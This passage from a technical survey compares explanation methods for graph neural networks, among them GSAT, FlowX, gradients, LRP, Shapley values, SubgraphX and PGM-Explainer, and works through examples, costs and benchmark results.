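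GSAT can fine-tune an existing network, which often improved the AUC further. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so the mask explains the fine-tuned network and not the original. This is a problem for someone who needs to explain a network already in use.

Even for the new network, the mask may not reflect what the predictor uses. An edge with a probability of 0.7 is absent from the explanation but present in 70% of the training samples, so the predictor can still learn from it. The component that assigns the probabilities also processes the whole graph first, so it could in principle infer the class and encode it in its choice of edges. The predictor could then learn this code instead of the content of the edges. Random sampling makes such a code less reliable but does not rule it out. Miao and colleagues cite similar doubts about attention weights in language models, which often fail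 to identify the features that most affect the output. Their ablation supports random sampling, since replacing it with fixed weights caused the largest drop in AUC, but it doesn't test whether the predictor ignores the edges outside the explanation.

They also prove that, under certain assumptions, their objective selects the subgraph that determines the label. One assumption is that the relation between subgraph and label is invertible. Without noise, the label would then have to identify the subgraph, so every graph in a class would need the same subgraph. Their example of solubility doesn't fit, because either a hydroxy or an amino group can make a molecule soluble. *GNNX-BENCH* (2023) gives another reason for doubt. It retrained graph networks after removing the edges that seven explanation methods ranked most important, and accuracy remained high. The labels in those datasets can apparently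 be predicted from several parts of the graph.

Other built-in masks vary more between runs. In the same experiments, IB-subgraph, which selects a subgraph without random sampling, had an average AUC of 91.0 on Mutag and 86.1 on BA-2Motifs, with a standard deviation of 28.4 on BA-2Motifs.

### Scoring paths instead of edges

Even a correct edge mask may not show which route information takes through the graph. *FlowX* (Gui, Yuan et al., 2022) gives the example of a traffic jam at a junction. An edge mask marks two roads into the junction and two roads out, but a planner who wants to build an overpass needs to know which incoming road feeds which outgoing one. GraphMask's separate gates for each layer reduce this ambiguity but don't remove it. If the gates are open for both incoming roads in layer 1 and both outgoing roads in layer 2, information could take any of the four routes.

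FlowX therefore scores message flows. A flow is a path that uses one edge in each layer, starting from a node's input and ending at a node's final state. There are far more flows than messages. If every node has ten incoming edges, including one from itself, a three-layer network has 30 messages per node but 1,000 flows ending at each node.

The scores start from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. If $\mathcal F$ is the set of all flows and $f(P)$ is the prediction score with only the flows in $P$, the value of a flow $F$ is

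$$\phi(F) = \sum_{P \subseteq \mathcal F \setminus \{F\}} \frac{|P|!\,\big(|\mathcal F| - |P| - 1\big)!}{|\mathcal F|!}\,\Big(f\big(P \cup \{F\}\big) - f(P)\Big)$$

A flow's value is the average change in the score when it joins the others, over every order in which the flows can join. Suppose there are two flows, and the score is 0.5 with neither, 0.6 with the first, 0.7 with the second and 0.9 with both. The first flow adds 0.1 if it joins first and 0.2 if it joins second, so its value is 0.15. The second flow's value is 0.25.

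Calculating this exactly is impossible for most networks, because there are too many flows and because a single flow can't be removed on its own. Removing an edge from one layer removes every flow that passes through it. Gui and colleagues instead sample different orders in which to remove edges from layers, and estimate the flows' values from the resulting changes. A further training stage adjusts the scores towards either necessary or sufficient explanations. Gui and colleagues report that FlowX outperforms existing methods on both. A path score is still harder to check than an edge score, because the obvious test is to delete only that path, which can't be done in the network as it normally runs.

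The table compares these methods with GraphMask as its paper describes it.

| Method | Fitted to | Mask covers | Hard or soft | What replaces a dropped edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphMask | Many examples (amortised) | Each layer separately | Nearly hard | A learned baseline vector |
| GNNExplainer | One example | All layers together | Soft, with a threshold afterwards | Nothing; its weight falls towards 0 |
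| PGExplainer | Many examples (amortised) | All layers together | Soft, with a ranking afterwards | Nothing; its weight falls towards 0 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | One example | All layers together | Hard | Nothing; the method recalculates neighbour counts |
| GSAT | Many examples, together with the network | All layers together | Soft scores, with random dropping in training | Nothing |
| FlowX | One example | Paths across layers | Soft scores | Nothing; the method removes edges from single layers |

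## How do gradient and relevance methods compare with learned masks?

Learned masks require either many training steps for each prediction or one long training run on many graphs. Gradient methods need no additional training. They use backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients when training a network, to measure how strongly the output responds to each edge. One backward pass scores every edge in every layer.

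### Edge gradients

To score an edge, we multiply its message by a variable $z$, which equals 1 in the ordinary network, and differentiate the output $f$ with respect to $z$:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z^{(k)}_{u,v}}\bigg|_{z=1} = \nabla_m f \cdot m^{(k)}_{u,v}$$

By the chain rule, the score is the gradient with respect to the message, multiplied by the message. This is the Input×Gradient method applied to messages. For the node that adds up 2, −2 and 1, the gradient with respect to each message is 1, which does not distinguish them. Multiplying by the messages gives the gradients with respect to $z$, which are 2, −2 and 1. The −2 message, which both minimal sufficient sets left out, is now included, and its negative score shows that it counted against the "yes".

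In this example, each score equals the change in the sum when the edge is removed. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) proves the same for linear networks of any depth, provided each edge has a separate variable in each layer. Removing several edges from one layer then changes the output by the sum of their scores. If all layers share one variable per edge, the equality can fail even in a linear network. Suppose a chemical bond carries a value of 3 to a neighbouring atom and back. The output is $3z^2$, where $z$ is 1 if the bond is present and 0 if it is removed. The gradient at $z = 1$ is 6, but removing the bond changes the output by only 3.

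Most networks are nonlinear, and a gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change. Suppose a node receives a single message of 10 and outputs its sigmoid, which is 0.99995. The gradient with respect to $z$ is about 0.0005, yet removing the message lowers the output to 0.5. Kakkad and colleagues list this problem, called saturation, as a weakness of simple gradient methods.

Differentiating the sum before the sigmoid solves the problem here, since that gradient is 10. But saturation can also occur inside the network. Suppose a hidden unit outputs the sum of its messages, capped at 1, and receives two messages with value 2. The gradient for each message is 0. Removing either message alone doesn't change the output, so testing the edges one at a time misses them as well. Dropping both because of their zero scores would change the unit's output from 1 to 0.

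### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients reduces the saturation problem by averaging the gradient while all the messages grow together from zero to full strength:

$$\mathrm{IG}^{(k)}_{u,v} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial z^{(k)}_{u,v}}\bigg|_{\text{every } z=\alpha} d\alpha$$

The baseline is a network in which every message is multiplied by 0. The message of 10 now gets a score of 0.49995, the full effect of removing it. For the two messages of 2, the hidden unit responds until $\alpha$ reaches 0.25, and each message gets a score of 0.5. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the output with all messages and the output with none. A program approximates the integral in, for example, 50 steps, each of which takes one forward and one backward pass.

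Schlichtkrull and colleagues point out that zero may be a poor baseline for integrated gradients on graph networks, for the same reason that GraphMask replaces dropped messages instead of deleting them. Much of the path from 0 to 1 can lie outside the range the network was trained on, and integrated gradients includes gradients from there in its average.

They also warn that integrated gradients undervalues information that travels through several layers. A two-layer example shows by how much. Node $v$ receives a message of 1 directly from node $d$ in layer 2. In the same layer it receives another 1 from node $u$, which had collected it from node $t$ in layer 1. The output is the sum:

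$$f = z_{d,v} + z_{t,u}\,z_{u,v}$$

| Edge | Layer | Change when removed | Gradient at 1 | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d$ to $v$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $t$ to $u$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $u$ to $v$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

When every $z$ is 0.5, the direct message arrives at half strength and the longer path delivers a quarter. The gradient for each edge on the longer path is $\alpha$, which averages 0.5. On a path of $L$ edges, each edge gets a score of $1/L$. The three removal effects sum to 3 but the output is 2, so some sharing is unavoidable if the scores have to add up to the output. But a reader who compares edges will conclude that the direct message matters twice as much as either message on the longer path.

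The two edges on the longer path still get equal scores, so path length alone does not favour the upper layer. Integrated gradients favour it when upper messages carry additional information. If $u$ also sends a value of 1 from its own initial state, its contribution to $v$ is $z_{u,v}(1 + z_{t,u})$. Removing the upper edge now changes the output by 2 and removing the lower one changes it by 1, a ratio of 2:1, but their integrated gradients are 1.5 and 0.5, a ratio of 3:1. This may partly explain why integrated gradients assigned so little attribution to the bottom layer in GraphMask's question-answering test.

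### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM scores nodes, using their states after the last layer. For a class $c$ with score $y^c$, Kakkad and colleagues give the score of node $n$ as

$$\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_{e_i}\,y^c\right)^{\!\top} e_n$$

where $e_n$ is the node's final state and $N$ is the number of nodes. If the average gradient is (0.5, −1), a node with state (3, 1) gets 0.5 and a node with state (1, 2) gets −1.5. An earlier version, CAM, works only for networks that average the node states before a final linear classifier, and Grad-CAM removes that restriction. Neither version shows which edges a node's final state depended on, so Grad-CAM is a poor substitute for an edge mask.

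### Relevance propagation and walks

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then repeats this down to the input. With $a_j$ for the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_{jk}$ for its weight to neuron $k$, a common rule is

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\,\hat w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i\,\hat w_{ik}}\,R_k, \qquad \hat w = w + \gamma \max(0, w)$$

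Each neuron's relevance $R$ comes from its share of the contributions to the layer above. The setting $\gamma$ gives extra weight to positive contributions. Suppose three neurons, each with activation 1, have weights 2, −2 and 1, so the output is 1. With $\gamma = 0$, their relevances are 2, −2 and 1, the same as Input×Gradient. With $\gamma = 1$, the adjusted weights are 4, −2 and 2, and the relevances are 1, −0.5 and 0.5. These still sum to 1, but the cancelling contributions are smaller.

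*Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) introduced GNN-LRP, which extends LRP to walks, the one-edge-per-layer paths that FlowX calls flows. GNN-LRP scores walks because the network uses the graph at every layer and so multiplies edge weights together. A first-order method has to split such a product among its edges, as integrated gradients did above. GNN-LRP instead assigns the whole value of 1 to the walk from $t$ through $u$ to $v$.

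The simplest version, GNN-GI, multiplies the gradients along the walk by the starting node's input:

$$R_{v_0,\dots,v_L} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial h^{(L)}_{v_L}}\,\frac{\partial h^{(L)}_{v_L}}{\partial h^{(L-1)}_{v_{L-1}}}\cdots\frac{\partial h^{(1)}_{v_1}}{\partial h^{(0)}_{v_0}}\;h^{(0)}_{v_0}$$

In a network with ReLU units and no bias terms, the scores of all walks add up to the output. GNN-LRP replaces each gradient step with the relevance rule, applied only to the next node on the walk.

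Schnake and colleagues tested the scores by removing nodes one at a time, choosing those whose removal should disturb the output least. Removals guided by GNN-LRP disturbed the output less than those guided by GNNExplainer on all six networks where they ran both, usually by a small margin. On a sentiment classifier, for example, the average disturbance was 20.12 for GNN-LRP, 20.37 for GNNExplainer and 22.89 for random removal. When they instead added nodes to raise the output quickly, GNNExplainer did slightly better on that classifier.

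The main drawback is computation time, because a full explanation takes one forward and backward pass per walk. A three-layer network on 30 fully connected nodes with self-connections has $30^4 = 810{,}000$ walks. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) scores whole subgraphs by taking advantage of the sections that many walks share. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026), first presented in 2023, finds the highest-scoring walks in polynomial rather than exponential time. Its search is exact for walks between single neurons and approximate for walks between nodes.

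He and colleagues propose a node-level search that they describe as exact. They tested it on a network that predicts how far a node is from the nearest infected node, where the correct path is known. Their search recovered 99.07% of the correct paths, compared with 91.12% for the approximate search, and both took about 8 seconds. But the claim of exactness seems too strong. For each node, the search keeps only the route to the output that scores best for the node's whole state. A different route might score better for the part of that state that came from a particular sender, so the search can discard a section of the best walk.

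### Same function, different scores

Schlichtkrull and colleagues object that LRP lacks implementation invariance, so two networks that compute the same function can receive different scores. Suppose a network outputs the sum of two node states, both equal to 1. LRP with $\gamma = 1$ gives each state a relevance of 1. A second network makes two copies of the first state, multiplies one by 2 and the other by −1, and adds both to the second state. Its output is the same for every input, but the relevances are now 1.2 and 0.8. The scores of any edges that supplied those states change as well.

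Gradients with respect to the two states are 1 in both networks. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) notes that integrated gradients is also implementation invariant. Schlichtkrull and colleagues consider this property important in language processing, where a large decoder often sits on top of the graph network. An edge's importance should not depend on how the decoder is implemented.

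Schnake and colleagues' case for LRP is a partial reply to this objection. In deep networks, gradients can change erratically between nearby inputs, an effect known as shattering, which makes the scores noisy. Multiplying gradients by inputs can also leave much of the output unassigned because of bias terms. LRP handles both problems better, and Input×Gradient is the special case of LRP in which the robustness settings are zero. A defender could add that if two networks compute their output differently, explanations of how they compute it may reasonably differ too.

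That last argument is right in principle, but it doesn't help in the example, where the scores shifted because two copies partly cancel. The argument about noise is stronger for deep networks than for the shallow ones common in graph learning. In the benchmark by Nerini and colleagues, which used two-layer networks, removing edges in LRP's order damaged the prediction faster than removing them in random order at 58% to 75% of the steps, depending on the task. For Input×Gradient, the range was 83% to 100%.

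### Attention weights

Some graph networks compute an attention weight for each edge and multiply that edge's message by it. Reading these weights requires no extra computation, so people often treat them as importance scores.

An attention weight doesn't account for the size of the message. If a node gives a weight of 0.9 to a message of 0.1 and a weight of 0.1 to a message of 5, the contributions are 0.09 and 0.5, so the edge with the lower weight contributes more. The weights at a node usually sum to 1, so a node with a single neighbour gives it a weight of 1 even if the message is zero. The weights also don't indicate whether later layers use what the node received. Attention is therefore most informative in a one-layer network whose messages are similar in size and have similar effects on the output.

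The gates in the role-labelling network had the same weakness, since they scaled messages but didn't show which ones the network needed. The gradient with respect to $z$ takes one backward pass to compute and avoids much of this problem because it depends on the attention weight, the message and the layers above.

### Gradients against learned masks

| Method | Cost per explanation | Same result every time | Training | Shows paths | Hard decisions |
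|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge gradient | One forward and one backward pass | Yes | None | No | No |
| Integrated gradients | One pair of passes per step | Yes | None | No | No |
| GNN-LRP | One pair of passes per walk | Yes | None | Yes | No |
| Attention weights | One forward pass | Yes | None | No | No |
| GraphMask, amortised | Two forward passes | Yes, but retraining can change it | Once per network | Partly, through its layers | Nearly |
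| GNNExplainer | 100 to 300 training steps | No | For every prediction | No | Only with a threshold |

According to Kakkad and colleagues, gradient and relevance methods are white-box, so they can't be used when a user can only submit inputs and read outputs. GraphMask and GNNExplainer have the same limitation, because both learn their masks by sending gradients through the network.

GNNExplainer is closely related to edge gradients. He and colleagues show that in a one-layer linear network, GNNExplainer keeps exactly the edges that contribute positively. For the three-message node, these are the edges carrying the messages 2 and 1. They also compared its masks with a simpler rule that gives an edge 1 if its gradient is positive and 0 otherwise. On a task that compares the number of red and blue neighbours, the two masks had an average cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 means that they are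 proportional. In the four-layer infection network, the similarity was 0.85.

The proof for deeper networks requires each edge's gradient to keep the same sign as the edge's weight goes from 0 to 1. This held for most edges in node classification on real data, but almost all gradients changed sign in graph classification. Where the result holds, GNNExplainer takes a hundred or more steps to reach nearly the same answer as one backward pass, and it discards the size of the gradients. He et al. suggest that this may explain why edge gradients beat GNNExplainer on some real datasets.

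Gradient methods also did better in the 2026 benchmark by Nerini and colleagues. They removed edges in order of importance and counted how many removals it took to change the prediction, up to a limit of 100, with fewer being better.

| Task | Input×Gradient | Integrated gradients | GNNExplainer | GraphMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node classification | 38.4 | 37.0 | 42.8 | 61.4 |
| Node regression | 24.5 | 24.9 | 40.7 | 56.3 |
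| Edge classification | 50.9 | 48.7 | 63.3 | 82.9 |
| Edge regression | 49.0 | 49.1 | 74.6 | 78.1 |

Input×Gradient averaged at most 0.03 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.9 to 2.7 seconds for GNNExplainer. Nerini and colleagues recommend Input×Gradient as the default because integrated gradients took far longer to produce almost the same results.

The advantage of gradient methods over GNNExplainer is believable, because it appears on all four tasks and fits the analysis by He and colleagues. But the results vary widely within each task, and the test favours gradient methods because it measures the effect of removing edges, which an edge gradient approximates, and because two-layer networks have few long paths for integrated gradients to undervalue. The GraphMask results are weaker evidence because of doubts about the implementation and its apparent lack of amortisation. The benchmark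 also left out PGExplainer, so it provides little evidence about amortised masks. On the star task, where the comparison did include amortised GraphMask, integrated gradients came second.

Gradient scores also don't establish which edges the network can do without, because removing many low-scoring edges together can change the output, as the example with two messages of 2 showed. A precaution that takes little compute is to rank the edges by gradient, replace the messages on the lowest-ranked ones, and run the network again to see whether the output changes.

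## How do perturbation and search methods compare with learned masks?

Perturbation methods change part of the graph and observe how the output responds. A simple example is replacing the lowest-ranked messages and running the network again. Learned masks also work this way. Schlichtkrull and colleagues class GraphMask as a perturbation method because masking a message amounts to adding a certain kind of noise to it. Kakkad and colleagues group GraphMask with GNNExplainer and a search method called SubgraphX.

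Other perturbation methods don't learn a mask. They remove edges or nodes one at a time, at random, or as part of a search. Most need only the network's outputs, so they can explain a network whose weights and gradients the user can't access.

### Removing one edge at a time

The simplest method removes a single edge and measures the change in the output, which He and colleagues call occlusion. If $E$ is the set of all edges and $f(S)$ is the output when only the edges in $S$ remain, the score of edge $e$ is

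$$\mathrm{Occ}(e) = f(E) - f(E \setminus \{e\})$$

Scoring each edge by removing it alone takes $n + 1$ runs of the network for $n$ edges. The scores can be misleading when two edges are interchangeable. Suppose a node outputs 1 if it receives a message on edge $c$ and on at least one of the edges $a$ and $b$, and 0 otherwise. With all three edges present, the output is 1. Removing $c$ changes it to 0, so $c$ scores 1. Removing either $a$ or $b$ leaves the other, so the output stays 1 and both score 0. The node outputs 0 with $c$ alone, but a reader would conclude from these scores that it needs only $c$.

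Removing edges in pairs would reveal this redundancy, but a graph with 1,000 edges has 499,500 pairs, and removing only two edges at a time would still miss cases where three are interchangeable. Schlichtkrull and colleagues mention the same weakness, and they consider even one-at-a-time removal too computationally demanding for realistic networks. With 3,000 edges and three layers, testing every message separately would take 9,000 runs per question.

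### Shapley values on edges

The Shapley value handles redundancy by averaging an edge's contribution to the output over every order in which the edges can be added, which is six orders for three edges. FlowX applies the Shapley value to paths.

| Order of joining | Added by $a$ | Added by $b$ | Added by $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a, b, c$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $a, c, b$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $b, a, c$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
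| $b, c, a$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $c, a, b$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $c, b, a$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

The earlier formula for flows gives the same values. Edge $a$ changes the output only when it is added to the subset $\{c\}$, which has weight $1!\,1!/3! = 1/6$. The three values add up to 1, which is the output with all edges minus the output with none.

Shapley values would also do well on the star graphs from the GraphMask paper. In the star with three black edges, two blue and two red, the network outputs 1 if black edges outnumber blue ones. Each black edge has a Shapley value of 0.53, each blue edge −0.30 and each red edge 0, so only edges of the two queried colours have non-zero values. Single-edge removal finds the black edges, because removing one produces a tie, but misses the blue ones. Erasure search keeps one black edge.

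Explaining one example at a time doesn't necessarily cause hindsight bias. Erasure search has this bias because it looks for the smallest set of edges that preserves the answer, while a Shapley value averages over all subsets, including those where a blue edge changes the answer. This assumes that the trained network still counts correctly when most of a star's edges are missing.

However, Shapley values are a poor guide to which edges one can drop. In the three-edge example, dropping either $a$ or $b$ leaves the output unchanged, but dropping both because they have the lowest values changes it. Papillon and Miolane (2026) warn in *TopoSHAP* that Shapley values are unsound for selection when two players can substitute for each other. More redundancy makes the problem worse. With ten interchangeable edges in place of $a$ and $b$, each would have a value of 1/110, or about 0.009, and a reader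 could easily dismiss them all.

Scores for pairs of edges make the redundancy visible. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, use Shapley interactions, which extend the Shapley value to groups. They start from the joint effect of two players beyond what each adds separately. With $c$ present, the joint effect of $a$ and $b$ is

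$$f(\{a,b,c\}) - f(\{a,c\}) - f(\{b,c\}) + f(\{c\}) = 1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$$

A negative value means the edges duplicate each other. For $a$ and $c$ with $b$ absent, the joint effect is +1, because neither has any effect without the other. An interaction score averages these joint effects over all subsets of the remaining players.

### Making Shapley values affordable

Exact values require running the model on all $2^n$ subsets, as an exact erasure search does. That takes 4,096 runs for the largest stars and about a billion for a molecule with 30 players. The usual alternative is to average the changes over random orders. With 1,000 edges, 100 random orders take about 100,000 runs.

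If we draw subsets instead of orders and make every subset equally likely, $a$ and $b$ get 1/4 each and $c$ gets 3/4, which adds up to 1.25 instead of 1. In large graphs, the sampler would also almost never test an edge in a nearly empty or nearly complete graph, since about 96% of the subsets of 100 edges contain between 40 and 60 edges. GNNShap, which scores the edges within reach of a target node, avoids this by sampling all subset sizes equally often, according to *Explainable AI for Jet Tagging* (2026). It also runs the sampling and the predictions on a graphics card (*Shapley-Value-Based Graph Sparsification for GNN Inference*, 2025).

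Muschalik and colleagues obtain exact values with far fewer runs by using the network's limited reach. Their method, GraphSHAP-IQ, treats nodes as the players and replaces an absent node's features with the average over the graph. After $L$ layers, a node's state depends only on nodes within $L$ steps. If the network then adds or averages the node states and applies a linear output layer, two nodes can have a joint effect only if both lie within $L$ steps of the same node, which may be one of the two. The method therefore runs the network only on subsets whose nodes all lie within $L$ steps of a single node. A chain of 30 atoms has 116 such subsets for a one-layer network. For a real 30-atom molecule, Muschalik and colleagues needed 7,693 runs instead of about a billion.

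The interactions can be informative in themselves. In a molecule that a network classified as containing benzene, the largest positive interaction was among the six carbon atoms of the benzene ring. An edge mask could highlight the same ring, but it wouldn't show that the network responded to the six atoms as a group. The computational savings shrink as graphs become denser or networks deeper, and the results are exact only with the linear output stage.

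*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) instead builds the network from polynomials so that Aumann–Shapley values can be computed exactly. These values are a continuous version of Shapley values in which all inputs grow together from nothing to full strength, as in integrated gradients. With polynomials, a few well-chosen points are enough to compute the integral that defines the values. The method, APEX, takes eight forward and backward passes for a network with four blocks. It suits someone designing a new network but can't help explain an existing one with ReLU units.

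### SubgraphX

SubgraphX looks for a single connected subgraph. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, argue that people find a connected piece of a graph easier to understand than scattered edges. The method uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs:

1. The root of the search tree is the whole graph. Each branch removes one node with its edges. If the graph falls apart, the search keeps the largest piece.
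2. Starting at the root, the search follows branches until the subgraph is small enough, for example ten nodes.
3. It scores the final subgraph and updates the record of every branch on the way there.
4. After 20 such descents, it returns the highest-scoring subgraph.

To choose a branch, the search adds the branch's average past reward $Q$ to a bonus for branches it has seldom tried:

$$Q + \lambda R\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + C}$$

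$R$ is the score of the subgraph that the branch leads to, $C$ counts the visits to that branch, $N$ counts visits to all branches from the same point, and $\lambda$ weights exploration. Suppose $\lambda = 5$ and $N = 9$. A branch with eight visits and $Q = R = 0.30$ has a total of 0.80. A branch with one visit and $Q = R = 0.25$ has a total of 2.13, so the search takes it despite its lower reward so far.

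SubgraphX scores a subgraph by its approximate Shapley value, treating the whole subgraph as one player and each other node within $L$ steps as a separate player. It samples 100 sets of these other nodes, runs the network on each set with and without the subgraph, and averages the difference in output. It sets the features of absent nodes to zero but leaves the edges in place, because graph networks are sensitive to changes in structure. Yuan and colleagues don't specify the probability of sampling each set, and a plain average estimates the Shapley value only if all set sizes are equally likely.

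Scoring a set as one player solves the selection problem. In the three-edge example, suppose the nodes to choose from are the senders of the messages on $a$, $b$ and $c$. The senders of $a$ and $c$ together have a value of 1, because adding them always raises the output from 0 to 1. The senders of $a$ and $b$ together have a value of only 1/2. With a limit of two senders, SubgraphX would return the sender of $c$ and one of the two redundant senders, which is a minimal sufficient set. A reader would not learn that the other redundant sender would have worked equally well.

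Because SubgraphX considers only connected subgraphs, if a molecule is mutagenic because of two nitro groups at opposite ends, the explanation has to include the atoms between them or leave one group out. The restriction to nodes within $L$ steps is an approximation. Muschalik and colleagues found joint effects between more distant nodes when the output stage was non-linear, and they name SubgraphX among the methods that implicitly treat such effects as negligible.

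Most of the computing time goes into scoring. To save time, the search considers at most 12 candidates for removal at each step, limited to the nodes with the fewest or the most neighbours. Each candidate takes 200 runs to score. Reducing a molecule from 25 atoms to 10 takes 15 removals, so a single descent can take about 36,000 runs, and all 20 descents can take up to 720,000. On 50 molecules, trying the most connected atoms first cut the time per molecule from 107.2 seconds to 21.5, but fidelity, the drop in the predicted probability after removing the explanation, fell from 0.66 to 0.61.

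Papillon and Miolane use a search that takes less computation, for networks that process rings as well as atoms and bonds. Their method, TopoSHAP, starts with all the atoms, bonds and rings and repeatedly removes the one whose removal lowers the output least. For $n$ starting elements, this takes at most $(n^2+n)/2$ runs, or 1,431 for a molecule with 25 atoms, 26 bonds and two rings. In the three-edge example, TopoSHAP would remove $a$ or $b$, then retest the two remaining edges and show that both are needed. Papillon and Miolane report that its explanations match or outperform those of graph-based methods and that it runs up to 112 times faster, but they acknowledge that the greedy search may miss the best set of a given size.

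### PGM-Explainer

*PGM-Explainer* (Vu and Thai, 2020) perturbs many nodes at once and fits a simpler statistical model, a Bayesian network, to the results. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows join variables and each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. The method explains a prediction about one node in three steps.

First, the method generates data by giving each node within $L$ steps of the target a fixed chance of having its features replaced by the average over all nodes. It then runs the graph network on the altered graph and records, for every node, whether its features changed and whether its prediction changed significantly. Vu and Thai repeated this between 400 and 4,000 times, depending on the dataset.

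Next, the method discards nodes that seem irrelevant, using statistical tests to check whether each node's record depends on the target's. It keeps the nodes that pass and, in its general form, any nodes that depend on those.

Finally, it searches for the Bayesian network $\mathcal B$ with the highest score

$$\log P(\text{data} \mid \mathcal B) - \frac{\log n}{2}\,\dim(\mathcal B)$$

where $n$ is the number of samples and $\dim(\mathcal B)$ is the number of free probabilities in the tables. With 800 samples, an additional probability has to raise the first term by more than 3.3 to be worth including. The search changes the diagram step by step for as long as the score improves.

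In one of Vu and Thai's examples, the fitted model gives a 47.2% chance that the graph network assigns node E its predicted role when nothing is known about the neighbours. The chance rises to 65.8% once the state and prediction of node A are known. Edge masks don't provide conditional probabilities like these. But the arrows in the fitted model show statistical dependence between nodes, and they need not follow the graph's edges or the messages the graph network sends.

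Random perturbation also reveals redundant nodes. If each of the three senders in the earlier example has a 50% chance of losing its message, the output is 1 in half of the samples where $a$ arrives and a quarter of those where it doesn't, so a test can detect $a$. The tests can still miss nodes that matter only in combination. If a prediction changes when exactly one of two nodes is altered, and each has a 50% chance of alteration, then whether either node is altered is independent of whether the prediction changes, so the method would discard both. Vu and Thai's guarantees assume that a Bayesian network can represent all the dependencies and independencies in the data exactly, which rules this case out.

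Vu and Thai compared three methods on six synthetic datasets with planted patterns, and PGM-Explainer was the most accurate. The gap was largest on a dataset they designed so that no single neighbour determines a node's role, where PGM-Explainer scored 95.3% and GNNExplainer 61.2%. On four of the others, PGM-Explainer scored at most nine points above GNNExplainer's published results, and on the remaining one it led GNNExplainer by 14 points. Vu and Thai could not reproduce the published results with the public code, which reached 72.9% instead of 92.5% on the first dataset. They also asked ten people to rate explanations for handwritten digits, but the high ratings for PGM-Explainer show plausibility rather than faithfulness.

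### Running time

Yuan and colleagues timed several methods on 50 molecules with an average of 25 atoms. The table gives each method's time per molecule and fidelity.

| Method | Time per molecule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search with exact Shapley values | More than 10 hours | Not available |
| Tree search with values sampled from all nodes | 865.4 s | 0.53 |
| SubgraphX | 77.8 s | 0.55 |
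| GNNExplainer | 16.2 s | 0.19 |
| PGExplainer | 0.02 s, after 362 s of training | 0.18 |

SubgraphX was 11 times faster than the version that sampled from all nodes, but most of this gain probably comes from taking 100 samples instead of 1,000. Yuan and colleagues used 1,000 for the slower version because sampling from a whole graph takes more samples to approximate well.

Even including training, PGExplainer's total time is lower than SubgraphX's from the fifth molecule and lower than GNNExplainer's from the twenty-third. For 10,000 molecules, SubgraphX would need nine days, GNNExplainer almost two days and PGExplainer less than ten minutes. SubgraphX has better fidelity scores, but they measure something close to what it searches for, the effect of adding or removing a subgraph.

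This comparison doesn't include GraphMask, but a trained gate network needs only two runs per explanation, so GraphMask should be closer in speed to PGExplainer than to SubgraphX. Nerini and colleagues measured much longer times, seemingly because they trained new gates for each prediction.

*Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) reports the same pattern for graphs whose edges appear over time. On a Wikipedia dataset, a tree search took about 110 seconds per explanation, while a Shapley method that needs no training took about 1.8 seconds. A trained explainer took about 1.1 seconds, but only after several hours of preprocessing. A good sampling method can therefore be nearly as fast as a trained one.

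*Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (2026) compares an amortised explainer with separate optimisation for each prediction on the same network. The amortised explainer took 0.66 milliseconds per explanation, 268 times faster than separate optimisation, and scored 0.91 for stability compared with 0.54. Separate optimisation had somewhat higher fidelity. This fits the earlier evidence on GraphMask, where gates fitted to one example found smaller sufficient sets than amortised gates.

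### Choosing between search and an amortised mask

The methods also differ in what they return. The next table lists each method's output and the approximate number of network runs per explanation for a graph with $n$ players.

| Method | What it returns | Network runs | Separate answer for each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-edge removal | A score for each edge | $n + 1$ | Possible, with one run per message |
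| Sampled Shapley values | A score for each edge or node | $n$ times the number of sampled orders | Possible, at a higher cost |
| SubgraphX | One connected subgraph | Up to about 720,000 for 25 nodes | No |
| TopoSHAP's greedy search | One set for each size | Up to $(n^2+n)/2$ | No |
| PGM-Explainer | Nodes and their conditional probabilities | 400 to 4,000 | No |
| GraphMask, amortised | A decision to keep or drop each message | 2, after training | Yes |

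Search is the better choice for a chemist who wants to understand a few predictions about small molecules. It doesn't need a trained explainer, which could distort the results if trained poorly, and the chemist may not have enough similar graphs to train one. A greedy search is quick enough to try first. For molecules with up to about 15 bonds, computing exact Shapley values for all the bonds takes at most 32,768 model runs and also shows which bonds counted against the prediction.

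An amortised mask makes more sense for explaining thousands of predictions, or graphs with thousands of edges, such as those of the question-answering network. It is also the practical way to find out which layer uses an edge. SubgraphX and PGM-Explainer alter a node's initial features, which affects every later layer and every edge that carries the node's information. Searching over messages instead would multiply the number of players by the number of layers.

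Someone who has trained an amortised mask can also search a few of the smaller graphs. If the search finds a sufficient set among the messages the mask keeps, the network may also have used the other messages in the mask.

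## How can anyone tell whether an edge explanation is right?

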